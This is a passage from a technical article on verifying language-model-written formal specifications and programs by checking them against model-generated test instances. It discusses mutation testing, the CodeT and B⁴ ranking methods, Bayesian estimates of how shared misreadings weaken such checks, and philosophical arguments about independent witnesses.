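| "For all" becomes "for some" | There is some type they do not share | SAT | SAT | Yes |
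| "And" becomes "or" | Neither of them repairs anything | UNSAT | UNSAT | Yes |
| "Not" disappears | Both repair every type | SAT | SAT | Yes |
| Yolanda becomes Zane | Stacy and Zane share no type | SAT | SAT | Yes |
| "Every type" becomes "televisions" | They do not share televisions | SAT | UNSAT | No |
| "Not both" becomes "exactly one" | Exactly one of them repairs each type | SAT | UNSAT | No |

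The two instances expose four of the six mutants. Of the remaining two, one is over-permissive and the other is over-restrictive, since it requires Stacy and Yolanda to cover all three types between them. A fuller positive instance, such as "Stacy repairs only radios and Yolanda repairs only televisions", would expose the over-restrictive mutant because neither Stacy nor Yolanda repairs VCRs.

In the law-school puzzle, neither of the wrong formulas that pass the check would do much damage. With the televisions-only formula, the solver accepts three of the five answer options, so the program fails the single-answer requirement. The "exactly one" formula still gives the right answer, because the other rules limit Yolanda to televisions and VCRs, and both this formula and the correct one then force Stacy to repair only radios. A rule that stands alone has no other rules or answer options to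 expose a wrong formula or make it harmless.

This kind of test does not require a reference formalization. If a model's formula and one of its mutants both pass every instance, the instances do not show which is right, and a solver can find a situation in which they differ. But the score depends on the choice of mutants. With only the first four in the table, the same two instances would have scored 100%. Artificial mutants may also be nothing like the mistakes that people or models make.

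### Real mistakes from a logic course

Cunha and Macedo took a large collection of real mistakes from Alloy4Fun and grouped them by logical equivalence, so that differently worded versions of one mistake counted once. In the exercise about courses, each rule had between 33 and 312 distinct wrong formalizations.

GPT-5 received the Alloy definitions, the rule to be tested and the earlier rules in the same exercise. Students could assume those earlier rules, and every instance had to obey them. The prompt also contained five sample test cases. Cunha and Macedo then ran the generated instances against each wrong formalization and counted the formalization as undetected if every instance gave the expected result.

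The enrolment example shows how a wrong formula can pass the tests. GPT-5 gave a positive instance in which a student takes a course. In its negative instance, a professor who is not a student takes two courses, and a student takes one of them. Formula B, which requires every student to take a course, fails because it allows the negative instance. Formula C, which bars professors from taking courses, passes both tests. GPT-5 would have needed an instance with someone like Cara, who is both a student and a professor, or Dan, who is neither, to show that Formula C is wrong.

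The next table gives the results for sets of different sizes:

| Instances of each kind | Rules counted | Wrong formalizations | Undetected | Average undetected share per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 5,587 | 2,204 | 38.1% |
| 2 | 34 | 4,623 | 814 | 17.0% |
| 3 | 36 | 4,395 | 525 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 35 | 5,129 | 446 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 35 | 4,816 | 348 | 6.4% |

A second instance of each kind cuts the undetected share by more than half, and a third helps considerably. After that the gains are small. If every pair of instances caught 62% of the errors independently of the other pairs, five pairs would miss less than 1%. They actually missed 6.4%, so some errors must be hard for GPT-5's instances to expose, however many it writes. Ten instances exposed every wrong formalization for only five of the 35 rules.

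Cunha and Macedo found better instances by brute force. For most rules, two positive and two negative instances could expose all the wrong formalizations. But the search used the list of mistakes. Without that list, they think even a human expert would find it extremely difficult or impossible to devise such a small set.

These percentages give every mistake the same weight, so they don't measure the chance that a wrong formula will pass. Formula C, for example, was the students' most common mistake on its rule, but it counts no more than a rarer one. The rows also cover different sets of rules, because Cunha and Macedo counted a rule only if all of its instances were valid. With five instances of each kind, eight of the 43 rules dropped out, and these may well have been the hardest to interpret.

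More importantly, people rather than GPT-5 wrote the wrong formalizations. The experiment therefore measures how well the instances distinguish wrong formalizations from correct ones, but not how often the same misreading affects both the formula and the instances. When GPT-5 shared a misreading with students, as with the word "colleagues" in one rule, the resulting instances were invalid and the rule was left out of the count. A model that checks its own formulas could leave a much larger share of the wrong ones undetected than 6.4%, even with equally varied instances.

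### Situations of unlimited size

Stacy and Yolanda have 49 possible combinations, so a person could test them all. But a university can have any number of people and courses, so no finite set of instances covers every case.

This hardly matters for some rules. Formulas A, B and C each set a condition that every person must meet separately, and the only fact about courses that affects it is whether the person takes any. If a university satisfies one formula but not another, some person in it meets one condition but not the other. The two formulas still give different results if everyone else and all but one of that person's courses are removed, so one person and one course are enough to tell the three formulas apart. Checking another rule in the same exercise, that a student cannot work with the same student in different projects, requires at least two students and two projects.

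Other rules need much larger instances. Suppose a course with more than 200 students must have a second teacher, and a model writes 300 instead of 200. Instances that list students one by one and stop at three will never expose the mistake. Jha and Seshia use rules of the form "n is greater than i" to prove that a system which sees only counterexamples below a fixed size can learn less than one without that limit. If two thresholds both lie above the limit, every number below the limit breaks both rules, so none of them can show which rule is right.

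Testing with small instances therefore assumes that most wrong formulas give a wrong result on at least one small instance. Alloy's users call this the *small scope hypothesis*, and Alloy's analyser depends on it. Cunha and Macedo's brute-force search supports the hypothesis for their exercises. In most cases, the instances that exposed every mistake needed no more than three elements of each basic type, such as three people and three courses. But these were teaching exercises, whose rules mostly concern who is related to what rather than large quantities. The result could easily be different for regulations with many thresholds.

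Users of proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, make the same assumption when they search for *countermodels*. A countermodel is a situation in which a supposed theorem is false, and finding one can save days of trying to prove the impossible. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes several tools for this. Nitpick, which is part of the proof assistant Isabelle, translates a statement into a simpler logic and uses a solver to search for a finite countermodel. Quickcheck tries random values. Chako, a tool for Lean, connects to a program that searches for models.

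Ammanamanchi and colleagues built their own checkers for Lean and ran them on 13 versions of five collections of maths problems, about 10,000 statements including duplicates. The checkers found 398 defects with machine-checked proof, including 79 counterexamples. One faulty statement is about whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Its conclusion is that x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, but the formalization doesn't specify u. The values x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0 satisfy the equation but reduce the conclusion to 0 = 1.

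The search works well here because a theorem should be true in every situation, so any countermodel proves that something is wrong. But the enrolment rule *should* be false of a university where Ben, who isn't a student, takes Logic. A solver can produce that situation from Formula A, but it cannot determine whether the rule forbids it. In an instance check, the model makes that decision when it labels an instance positive or negative.

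Countermodel search also misses statements that are true but too weak. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a problem that required proving an inequality and determining when its two sides are equal. The formal version contained only the inequality, which is true and therefore has no countermodel.

### Hundreds of positive tests and ten negative ones

In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested formalizations with far more instances than the other studies. They asked six models to write a specification for each of the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval, using the language of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. A specification states which outputs are correct for each input. In one problem, a program must sort the numbers at every third position of a list and leave the rest alone. Given [3, 5, 2, 1], it should return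 [1, 5, 2, 3].

An existing test collection supplied about 756 positive instances per problem, each a pair of an input and its correct output. For the negative instances, the researchers used mutation testing in reverse. They ran mutants of the correct *program* and kept ten wrong outputs for each problem. For the sorting problem, the output [3, 5, 2, 1] would be a good negative instance because it exposes a specification that only requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, an error no positive instance can reveal.

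Specifications in Rocq are often too complicated for a solver to decide automatically, so Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best prover of the six, had to prove that a specification accepted each positive instance. For each negative instance, it first judged whether the specification accepted the instance, and tried to prove acceptance only if the answer was yes. A specification failed if Gemini could prove that the specification accepted any wrong output.

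| Model that wrote the specifications | Valid syntax | Passed first positive test | Passed all positive tests | Also passed negative tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Gemini passed on 46 of the 164 problems, or 28%, but this doesn't measure how many of its specifications were correct. Yang and colleagues also had experts write and review specifications for the same problems, and Gemini could prove that only 50 of these, or 30%, accepted all the positive instances. A proof may fail because the specification is wrong or just because the proof is difficult. Newer models are much better at formal proof, so repeating the study with them would probably produce higher scores even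 with identical specifications.

Surprisingly, the negative tests eliminated none of the 107 specifications that had passed all the positive tests (last two columns). Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass so many positive tests are usually precise enough to reject wrong outputs too. They suggest that a specification for a simple program has few ways to be too loose.

Positive tests cannot guarantee this, however many there are, so the conclusion depends on the ten negative ones. Those are rather lenient, because a specification also passes if Gemini wrongly judges that it rejects the output, or correctly judges that it accepts the output but cannot prove it. The second problem is probably minor for these 107 specifications, because Gemini had already proved hundreds of similar statements about each of them and could most likely have proved one more. The remaining risks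 are that Gemini misjudged an output, or that a specification has an error that ten outputs from broken programs do not reveal.

Yang and colleagues also tried to prove that the specifications that passed were equivalent to the experts' versions, and succeeded for 31%. A failed proof doesn't show that two versions differ, so the share of passing specifications that are equivalent to the experts' could be anywhere from 31% to 100%.

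## Why agreement is taken as evidence of correctness

A wrong formula can pass an instance check if the model makes the same mistake in the instances. Researchers who rely on the check argue that this seldom happens, so a pass makes it much more likely that the formula is correct.

### The premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. A model gets instances right more often than formalizations.
2. A wrong formalization is likely to clash with at least one correct instance.
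3. The model's errors in the instances are independent of its errors in the formalization.
4. Therefore, a formalization and its instances are unlikely to agree unless both are right.

Raza and Milic-Frayling compare their check to a machine-learning ensemble, in which several models answer the same question and their agreement counts as evidence. In their "semantic ensemble", the predictors have different but related tasks, formalizing a rule and writing instances of it. They consider a pass trustworthy because several "independent semantic relationships" hold at once, and they say a program and its test case are unlikely to contain the same error.

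Some simple algebra shows how much of this the argument needs. Suppose every instance describes a complete situation, and let c be the chance that the model labels it correctly as positive or negative. Let d be the chance that a wrong formula treats the situation differently from the rule. A correct formula passes whenever the label is right, so its chance of passing is c. A wrong formula can pass in two ways. Either it treats the situation correctly and the label is right, or it treats the situation wrongly and the label is wrong too. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is

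c(1 − d) + (1 − c)d

Formula B wrongly allows a situation in which Ben takes Logic but isn't a student. If the model also mislabels that situation as positive, the two errors match and Formula B passes the check.

A correct formula's chance of passing exceeds a wrong one's by d(2c − 1). This difference is zero if wrong formulas never disagree with the rule on the chosen instances (d = 0), or if the labels are no better than chance (c = ½). The labels therefore have to be right more than half the time, but they don't have to be more accurate than the formulas. If a model got 95% of its formulas and 90% of its instances right, a pass would still be evidence that a formula is correct. Accurate instances are useful mainly because they let more correct formulas pass.

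### Four passes and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a formalization is correct once it has passed n instances:

P(correct | n passes) = p aⁿ / (p aⁿ + (1 − p) bⁿ)

Here p is the share of the model's formalizations that are correct, a is the chance that a correct one passes an instance, and b is the chance that a wrong one does. The powers assume that every wrong formalization has the same chance of passing each instance, regardless of its results on the other instances.

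If p = 0.7, a = 0.95 and b = 0.4, and the model formalizes 1,000 rules and writes four instances for each, then 700 formalizations are correct and 300 are wrong. About 81% of the correct ones (0.95⁴), or 570, pass all four instances. About 2.6% of the wrong ones (0.4⁴), or roughly 8, also pass. A formalization that passes is therefore correct with a probability of about 0.987.

Some wrong formalizations may share their error with the instances, for example because the model misread a word in the rule the same way both times. If 10% of the wrong formalizations do, these 30 pass as often as correct ones, so about 24 of them pass, along with about 7 of the other 270. The probability that a passed formalization is correct then drops to about 0.948, which means the error rate among passed formalizations rises from 1.3% to 5.2%.

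If s is the share of wrong formalizations with a shared error, the formula becomes

P(correct | n passes) = p aⁿ / (p aⁿ + (1 − p)[s aⁿ + (1 − s) bⁿ])

As n grows, bⁿ becomes negligible compared with aⁿ, and the probability approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)s)

With p = 0.7 and s = 0.1, this limit is about 0.959, and adding more instances cannot raise the probability above it.

| Instances passed | Probability correct, no shared errors | Probability correct, 10% shared | Correct formalizations that pass |
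|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 84.7% | 83.0% | 95% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 90.0% | 90% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 94.8% | 81% |
| 8 | 99.96% | 95.9% | 66% |

Adding instances also makes the check reject more correct formalizations, because any bad instance can fail one. Going from four instances to eight raises confidence by about one percentage point if 10% of errors are shared, but it also raises the share of correct formalizations rejected from a fifth to a third.

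Reaching 99% confidence with p = 0.7 requires s to be below about 2.4%, however many instances there are. The value of s for real models has to be measured, and it depends on how often their errors coincide. It probably also depends on the kind of error. If a model accidentally writes "for some" instead of "for all", nothing would cause the same slip in an instance that has no quantifier. But a misinterpreted word can easily affect both the formalization and the instances.

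This matters for newer models, which make fewer mistakes. If accidental slips disappear faster than misunderstandings, s rises as p rises. Suppose a better model gets 95% of its formalizations right, but half of its remaining errors also appear in the instances. The limit is then 97.4%, so the check can remove only about half of the errors.

### CodeT: many programs and many tests

*CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gave the first clear statement of the argument as it applies to programs. At the time, OpenAI's Codex models often produced a correct program among 100 attempts, but users had no good way to find it. The strongest Codex model solved 47.0% of HumanEval's short Python problems with one attempt, whereas at least one of 100 attempts was correct for 92.1% of them.

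In CodeT, the model writes test cases as well as programs. Each test case consists of an input and the output the model predicts for it. The prompt for the tests contains the problem and an empty function, but none of the model's programs. The researchers also removed the worked examples from the problem descriptions, because the model could have copied them as tests.

CodeT then runs every program on every test and groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Each group, along with the tests it passes, forms a *consensus set*. If S_x is the set of programs in the group and S_y is the set of tests they pass, the score is

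f(S) = |S_x| |S_y|

or the number of programs times the number of tests. CodeT returns any program from the set with the highest score.

In the paper's example, the task is to return the square of a number. Two programs pass the same three tests, so their set scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT therefore chooses one of the two programs that agree, even though each passes fewer tests.

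Chen, Zhang and colleagues state two assumptions:

- The model's programs and tests are independent random samples for the given problem.
- Incorrect programs are often diverse, so two of them are very unlikely to behave alike by chance.

RANSAC, a 1981 method for fitting a model to noisy data, also treats agreement as evidence of correctness. It repeatedly guesses a model from a few data points and keeps the guess that agrees with the most other points. This works because bad data points seldom agree on the same wrong answer.

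To check whether both halves of the score were useful, the researchers also ranked the consensus sets by programs alone and by tests alone. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems for which each method chose a correct program.

| Codex model | Single attempt | Most programs | Most tests | CodeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5% | 41.2% | 29.9% | 44.5% |
| code-davinci-001 | 39.0% | 44.4% | 35.0% | 50.2% |
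| code-davinci-002 | 47.0% | 55.9% | 58.4% | 65.8% |

For the two weaker models, choosing the program that passed the most tests was worse than making a single attempt. Incorrect tests can make a wrong program score higher than a correct one. The researchers call a test "toxic" if some generated program passes it but the reference solution doesn't, and models that wrote less accurate tests also wrote more toxic ones. Combining both counts helped with every Codex model. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, CodeT raised the strongest model's score from 58.1% to 67.7%. It helped far less on competition problems, where the model seldom wrote a correct program. Scores rose from 0.7% to 2.1% on one collection and from 1.8% to 2.2% on another. These results are dated, since Codex was far weaker than current models, but later work still builds on the method.

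One of the paper's examples shows why the number of programs matters. The task is to detect whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. Six wrong programs, which only check for withdrawals, passed 255 tests, while 79 correct programs passed 248. The correct programs still scored much higher as a group because there were so many more of them.

In its experiments, CodeT scored each group of programs that passed the same tests by multiplying the number of tests by the square root of the number of programs. The researchers used the square root because they thought that passing more tests should count for more than having more programs in the group. For a task about removing vowels from a text, 41 programs missed the capital letters and passed 147 tests, and 31 correct programs passed 170. Multiplying the two counts directly gives the wrong programs the higher score, 6,027 to 5,270. With the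 square root, the correct programs score higher, 947 to 941. The choice between a right and a wrong answer can thus depend on how the score weighs the two kinds of agreement, which the assumptions don't settle.

### Independent samples, related errors

Having the model write programs and tests in separate runs literally satisfies CodeT's first assumption, but the errors in those runs may still be related. Suppose one rule in ten contains a confusing word, and a model misreads those rules 80% of the time and the others 2% of the time. It writes each formula in one run and the instances for it in another.

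The model misreads about 10% of the rules when it writes formulas. About 66% of the misread formulas would have misread instances too, because most of them belong to rules with a confusing word, which the model usually misreads again. If the errors were unrelated, the figure would be only about 10%. Even if the check caught every misread formula whose instances reflected a correct reading, it would raise the proportion of correct formulas only from 90% to 93%.

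CodeT failed in a similar way on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, where code-cushman-001 wrote a correct program but CodeT ranked a wrong consensus set first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about 20% of these cases to causes such as ambiguous wording, missed corner cases and missing import statements. They attributed the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem and therefore writing both programs and tests for the wrong task. They concede that their assumption about diverse errors does not always hold.

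### B⁴: a statistical treatment

CodeT's score is a rule of thumb. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *B⁴*, asked what the best possible choice would be when both the programs and the tests are doubtful. In their example, a program should add two numbers, and a model has written four programs and five tests:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
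| Program 2 | pass | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Program 3 | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Program 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |

Programs 1 and 2 are correct, and Tests 4 and 5 are wrong. Anyone who simply counted passes would choose Program 3.

The statistical approach considers every way of dividing the programs and tests into correct and incorrect ones, and asks which division is most probable given the results. All correct programs must behave alike, passing every correct test and failing every incorrect one. The results for incorrect programs are less predictable. The probabilities depend on four unknown rates:

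- θ_x, the share of programs that are correct
- θ_y, the share of tests that are correct
- θ₁, the chance that an incorrect program passes a correct test
- θ₀, the chance that an incorrect program passes an incorrect test

Since nobody knows these rates in advance, the method averages over possible values, giving more weight to plausible ones. With a convenient choice of weights, the average for each rate reduces to the Beta function. The score is the product of four Beta functions, which is why it is called B⁴.

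There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to label the four programs and five tests as correct or incorrect. But the correct programs must all pass the same tests, and the method treats programs with identical results alike, so it only has to compare the three consensus sets. With the settings in the paper's example, the set with Programs 1 and 2 scores about ten times as high as the one with Program 3. CodeT also scores the first set higher, 6 to 4.

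To choose realistic weights, Chen, Hong and colleagues measured θ₀ and θ₁ on HumanEval for five models, including Codex. For most problems, θ₀ was close to zero, because an incorrect program can pass an incorrect test only if its output has exactly the flaw that the test expects, which seldom happens by accident. This seems to support the premise of independent errors, but it doesn't carry over well to an instance check, because a formula can only accept or reject an instance, while a program can return many different wrong outputs. If Formula B and a label are both wrong about Ben, they must agree.

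Because θ₀ is an average, it can also hide the dangerous case in which one misreading affects many programs and tests. θ₀ stays low if most of the model's wrong tests contain arithmetic slips that no program repeats. The researchers acknowledge that θ₀ can rise when a model misinterprets a problem, and that similar mistakes in two programs can make the programs' test results related, which their calculation ignores.

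The rate θ₁ varied greatly between problems and was spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1. In data from a model named CodeGen it was about 0.4, the same as b in the worked example above. But the variation matters as well as the average. If b is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the share of wrong programs that pass n correct tests is

∫₀¹ bⁿ db = 1/(n + 1)

With four tests, 20% of wrong programs would pass them all. If every wrong program instead had the average chance of passing each test, one half, only about 6% would. The share is higher when the chances vary because a few tests remove the programs with easily caught errors and leave those with subtle ones.

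Cunha and Macedo's results for formalizations look similar. On average, 17% of a rule's wrong formalizations passed two positive and two negative instances. The worked example is rather optimistic about how quickly instances expose mistakes, because it assumed that only 2.6% of wrong formalizations would pass four instances. Using 17% instead lowers the probability that a formalization is correct after four passes from 98.7% to about 92%, even without shared errors.

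Chen, Hong and colleagues also proved when the simpler methods work. Counting passes becomes reliable as the number of correct tests grows, but fails as the number of incorrect programs grows, because eventually one of them passes more tests than the correct programs do. CodeT has a different weakness. With a fixed set of tests and more and more programs, it chooses correctly if

(share of correct programs) × (tests they pass)

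is greater than the same product for every group of wrong programs. Suppose 30% of the programs are correct and pass 20 tests, while 40% share a misreading and pass 12. The products are 6 and 4.8, so the correct programs win if there are enough samples. If the misread programs pass 16 tests instead, their product is 6.4 and they win. Generating more programs then makes the wrong choice even more certain, much as adding instances cannot remove a shared error.

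The researchers tested B⁴ with five models, using only problems for which some but not all of the programs were correct. B⁴ chose a correct program about 6% to 7.5% more often than CodeT in relative terms, and 10% to 12% more often when fewer than half of the programs were correct. The largest improvement was on difficult competition problems, where the rate of choosing a correct program rose from 16% to 24%. The researchers reported results with settings from the range that worked best on these same benchmarks, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere.

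### Witnesses who tell the same story

In 1946, C. I. Lewis argued that agreement is convincing even among unreliable witnesses, provided they tell their stories independently. A false witness could tell any of a very large number of stories, so several false witnesses are unlikely to choose the same one (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*). CodeT relies on essentially the same idea when it assumes that incorrect programs are diverse.

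Suppose one of ten equally likely suspects committed a crime. Each witness names the right person 30% of the time and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. A suspect named by one witness has a 30% chance of being guilty, but if two independent witnesses name the same person, the chance rises to 62%. The next table compares these witnesses with others who copy or guess.

| Witnesses | One names the suspect | Two agree | Three agree |
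|---|---|---|---|
| Right 30% of the time, independent | 30% | 62% | 86% |
| Right 30% of the time, but the others copy the first | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Guess at random, independent | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Agreement is therefore useful only if the witnesses are sufficiently independent and each has some credibility, as Lewis insisted. He observed that if independence didn't matter, unreliable witnesses who "got together and fudged their stories into agreement" would be providing evidence that those stories were true. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independent witnesses need no individual credibility, because enough agreement among them would eventually leave truth-telling as the only explanation.

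Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, showed that Lewis was right under the usual definition of independence. Let A be a claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be two witnesses' reports that A is true. The reports are *conditionally independent* if

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, ¬A) = P(E₂ | ¬A)

This means that once we know whether A is true, hearing the first report tells us nothing more about what the second witness will say. If neither report on its own changes the probability of A, it follows from Bayes' rule that both together don't change it either:

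P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A)

If each report on its own makes A more probable, the two together make it more probable still. In the instance check, labels that are no better than coin flips are like witnesses without credibility. A formula's agreement with them is no evidence that the formula is correct, because d(2c − 1) is zero when c = 1/2.

The argument requires only conditional independence. Olsson points out that independent witnesses usually agree more often than chance because they report on the same facts. A good model's formulas and instances will likewise agree often because both follow the rule, so a high pass rate is not a sign that their errors are related. The errors are related if a wrong formula makes matching wrong instances more likely, as it does when one misreading explains both. Olsson adds that some dependence weakens the evidence from agreement but need not make it worthless.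 In the worked example, the shared errors reduce the final probability from 0.987 to 0.948, still well above the initial 0.7.

Michael Huemer published an earlier version of the proof in 1997 but later rejected its conditions. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he requires only that one witness's report have no effect on the claim's probability when the other witness does not confirm it. Under this condition, agreement can support a claim, but a single report also raises the claim's probability for someone who doesn't yet know what the other witness will say, since the other might confirm it. Each witness therefore still has some credibility in the ordinary sense.

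Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that greater agreement doesn't always mean a higher probability of truth, whichever measure of coherence is used, even if the witnesses are independent, individually credible and equally reliable. They constructed two sets of three claims, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One set is more likely to be true if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other if they are more reliable. So whichever set a measure ranks as more coherent, the other is more probable at some level of reliability. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 by a different method. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, however, more coherent sets were also more probable in most cases, for almost all the established measures.

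The probability that a formalization is correct therefore depends on more than the number of instances it passes. With the same four passes, and 10% of wrong formalizations sharing their error with the instances, a formalization is about 95% likely to be correct if the rule is one of a kind that the model formalizes correctly 70% of the time. For difficult rules that the model gets right only 10% of the time, the probability is 46%.

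## Whether instances are easier to get right than rules

The argument for the check begins with the premise that a model gets instances right more often than formalizations. The check can work even if the premise is false, but more correct formulas pass when the instances are accurate.

### Reasons to expect a difference

A model formalizing the rule that Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs has to choose a quantifier, decide its scope, and put "not" and "and" in the right places. It can write a negative instance just by naming a type of machine and stating that both people repair it. Raza and Milic-Frayling argue that a model can infer such facts from the wording without a logical formulation.

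The model can also choose an instance about someone whose case is obvious, whereas a formula has to be right about everyone, including awkward cases such as Cara, who is both a student and a professor.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, a 2025 study, offers some indirect support for the idea that instances are easier to get right than rules. It tested how well language models translated 112 requirements from two aerospace systems into temporal logic, whose formulas can express that something always holds, or holds until something else happens. The models were good at picking out the individual facts in a requirement but struggled to combine them correctly. In one case, GPT-4o's formula wrongly required an output to be set immediately when the system entered a certain mode. An instance consists mostly of individual facts, so generating one should avoid many of these errors.

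However, labelling an instance can take more work than writing the rule. Suppose the rule is that pay equals the hourly wage times the minutes worked, divided by 60. The model can write the formula by almost copying the sentence, but for a positive instance with a wage of $12 and 50 minutes of work, it must also calculate the pay, $10. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (2025) tested small Llama and Qwen models on similar problems without letting them write out their reasoning. The models produced the right expression more often than they calculated its value correctly. Written reasoning or a calculator should remove most of this difficulty.

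Negative instances also require knowing where the rule's boundary lies. If courses with more than 200 students need a second teacher, a course with 1,000 students and one teacher clearly breaks the rule. But that instance wouldn't expose a formula that uses 300 instead of 200, or "at least 200" instead of "more than 200". Only a course with exactly 200 students would expose the second mistake, and that is also the case a careless reader is most likely to mislabel.

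### What went wrong in failed checks

Raza and Milic-Frayling examined a sample of cases in which semantic self-verification did not pass, and classified the reasons:

| Reason | Share of failed checks |
|---|---|
| Only the program was wrong | 53.3% |
| Program and example were both wrong | 23.3% |
| The program was not well-formed | 13.3% |
| Only the example was wrong | 10.0% |

The program was therefore wrong in about 77% of the failures, and an example was wrong in 33%. Raza and Milic-Frayling think this fits their expectation that examples are generally simpler to infer than programs. They don't give the sample size, but the percentages would fit 30 cases (16, 7, 4 and 3).

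The sample contains only failures, so these figures are not error rates. A correct, well-formed program can fail only if an example is wrong, so every such program in the sample comes with a wrong example. The sample leaves out the many correct programs that had correct examples and therefore passed, as well as any errors the check missed.

The overall error rates also depend on how many checks failed, which varied a lot between datasets. On AR-LSAT, 78% of the questions did not pass. If a third of those had a wrong example, at least 26% of all questions did. On ProofWriter, only 25% did not pass, and the same calculation gives 8%. The researchers don't say which datasets their sample came from.

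The sample is better evidence about which kind of error is more common. A mislabelled example always makes a correct program fail, but a wrong program can pass if the examples miss its error. Failures should therefore under-represent wrong programs, yet among the failures wrong programs were still far more common than wrong examples. A program has more in it to get wrong, though, because it includes definitions and answer options as well as the constraints.

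### GPT-5's instances for Alloy

In the Alloy experiment, Cunha and Macedo could compare every instance with a reference formalization. They had GPT-5 write 258 instances, six for each rule, with each of three prompts, which contained different numbers of sample test cases:

| Samples in the prompt | Valid syntax | Possible situation | Obeyed earlier rules | Correctly labelled | Share of 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
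| Five | 255 | 255 | 252 | 247 | 96% |
| One | 226 | 208 | 206 | 205 | 79% |
| None | 137 | 120 | 119 | 118 | 46% |

Each column counts only instances that also passed the tests to its left. Most of the instances that failed did so because of syntax errors. With every prompt, between 97% and 99% of the instances that described a possible situation were valid. GPT-5 therefore seems to have learned from the samples how to write an Alloy test case rather than what the rules meant. Cunha and Macedo suspect that such test cases are rare in its training data.

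With five samples in the prompt, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's instances and 67% of GPT-5 Mini's were valid. Claude Opus 4.1 made no syntax errors, but 56 of its 258 instances broke an earlier rule they were supposed to obey.

Cunha and Macedo ran the best prompt three times and examined all 30 invalid instances out of 774. Eleven used the wrong notation for an empty relation, which a simple program could correct. Five violated earlier rules. For three of these, GPT-5 had written valid instances when the earlier rule was itself being tested, so it could apply that rule alone but not together with another.

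The remaining 14 contradicted the reference, and 13 of them were negative instances. They came from only three rules:

- **"A professor cannot teach colleagues"** accounted for nine. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, but the reference means professors who teach a course together.
- **A rule that users can see everyone's ads, but other photos only from people they follow,** accounted for three. GPT-5 read "can see" as "must see".
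- **"Only students work on projects and projects must have someone working on them"** accounted for one. GPT-5 assumed that a student who is also a professor can't work on a project.

Cunha and Macedo conclude that GPT-5 struggles more with negative instances, though only for rules that people may also find ambiguous. Another possible explanation is that all three misreadings made the rule too strict. An overly strict reading forbids some situations that the rule allows, so its negative instances can be wrong. Its positive instances are still right, because the rule allows everything the reading allows.

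Reading a rule too loosely has the opposite effect, which explains the one invalid positive instance. For the rule "Components cannot be their own parts", GPT-5 allowed component A to be part of B while B was part of A. If a model tended to read rules too loosely, most of its wrong instances would be positive.

The high average doesn't make the instances reliable for a rule that the model misreads. GPT-5 generated three negative instances of the rule about colleagues in each of three runs, and all nine were wrong. Cunha and Macedo didn't ask GPT-5 to formalize the rules, so their results don't show whether its formulas would have been less accurate than its instances.

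### Tests that need a calculated answer

Experiments with programs do allow such a comparison. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models write a program and ten tests for each problem in two collections. The researchers checked the tests' expected outputs against reference solutions. These are the results for HumanEval:

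| Model | Valid inputs | Correct outputs | All ten outputs correct | Correct programs | Correct programs, stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 89.8% | 59.2% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.7% | 89.1% | 56.7% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5% | 84.7% | 49.4% | 79.9% | 73.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 97.2% | 84.9% | 44.5% | 86.0% | 81.7% |

For GPT-4o and Claude, a single expected output was about as likely to be correct as an entire program. This counts against the premise, because a program counts as correct only if it is right for every input, and even a faulty one is right for many. Running GPT-4o's program would probably have produced the correct output for a given input more often than asking GPT-4o directly. On MBPP, the other collection, outputs were 7 to 11 percentage points more accurate than programs under the stricter tests, which is more favourable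 to the premise.

Most of the difficulty in writing an instance is getting the output right. *Nexus* (2025) examined the wrong tests that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for seven benchmarks and found that about 80% or more of the errors on each were in the expected output rather than the input. The specification system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) avoids this problem by having a model choose the inputs and an oracle supply the outputs. That isn't possible for a new rule that has no reference formalization.

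About 41% of GPT-4o's ten-test suites for HumanEval contained at least one wrong output, so a correct program would fail at least one test on about four problems in ten. If each output had independently had an 89.8% chance of being correct, about 66% of suites would have contained an error, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain problems, much as GPT-5's were in the rule about colleagues.

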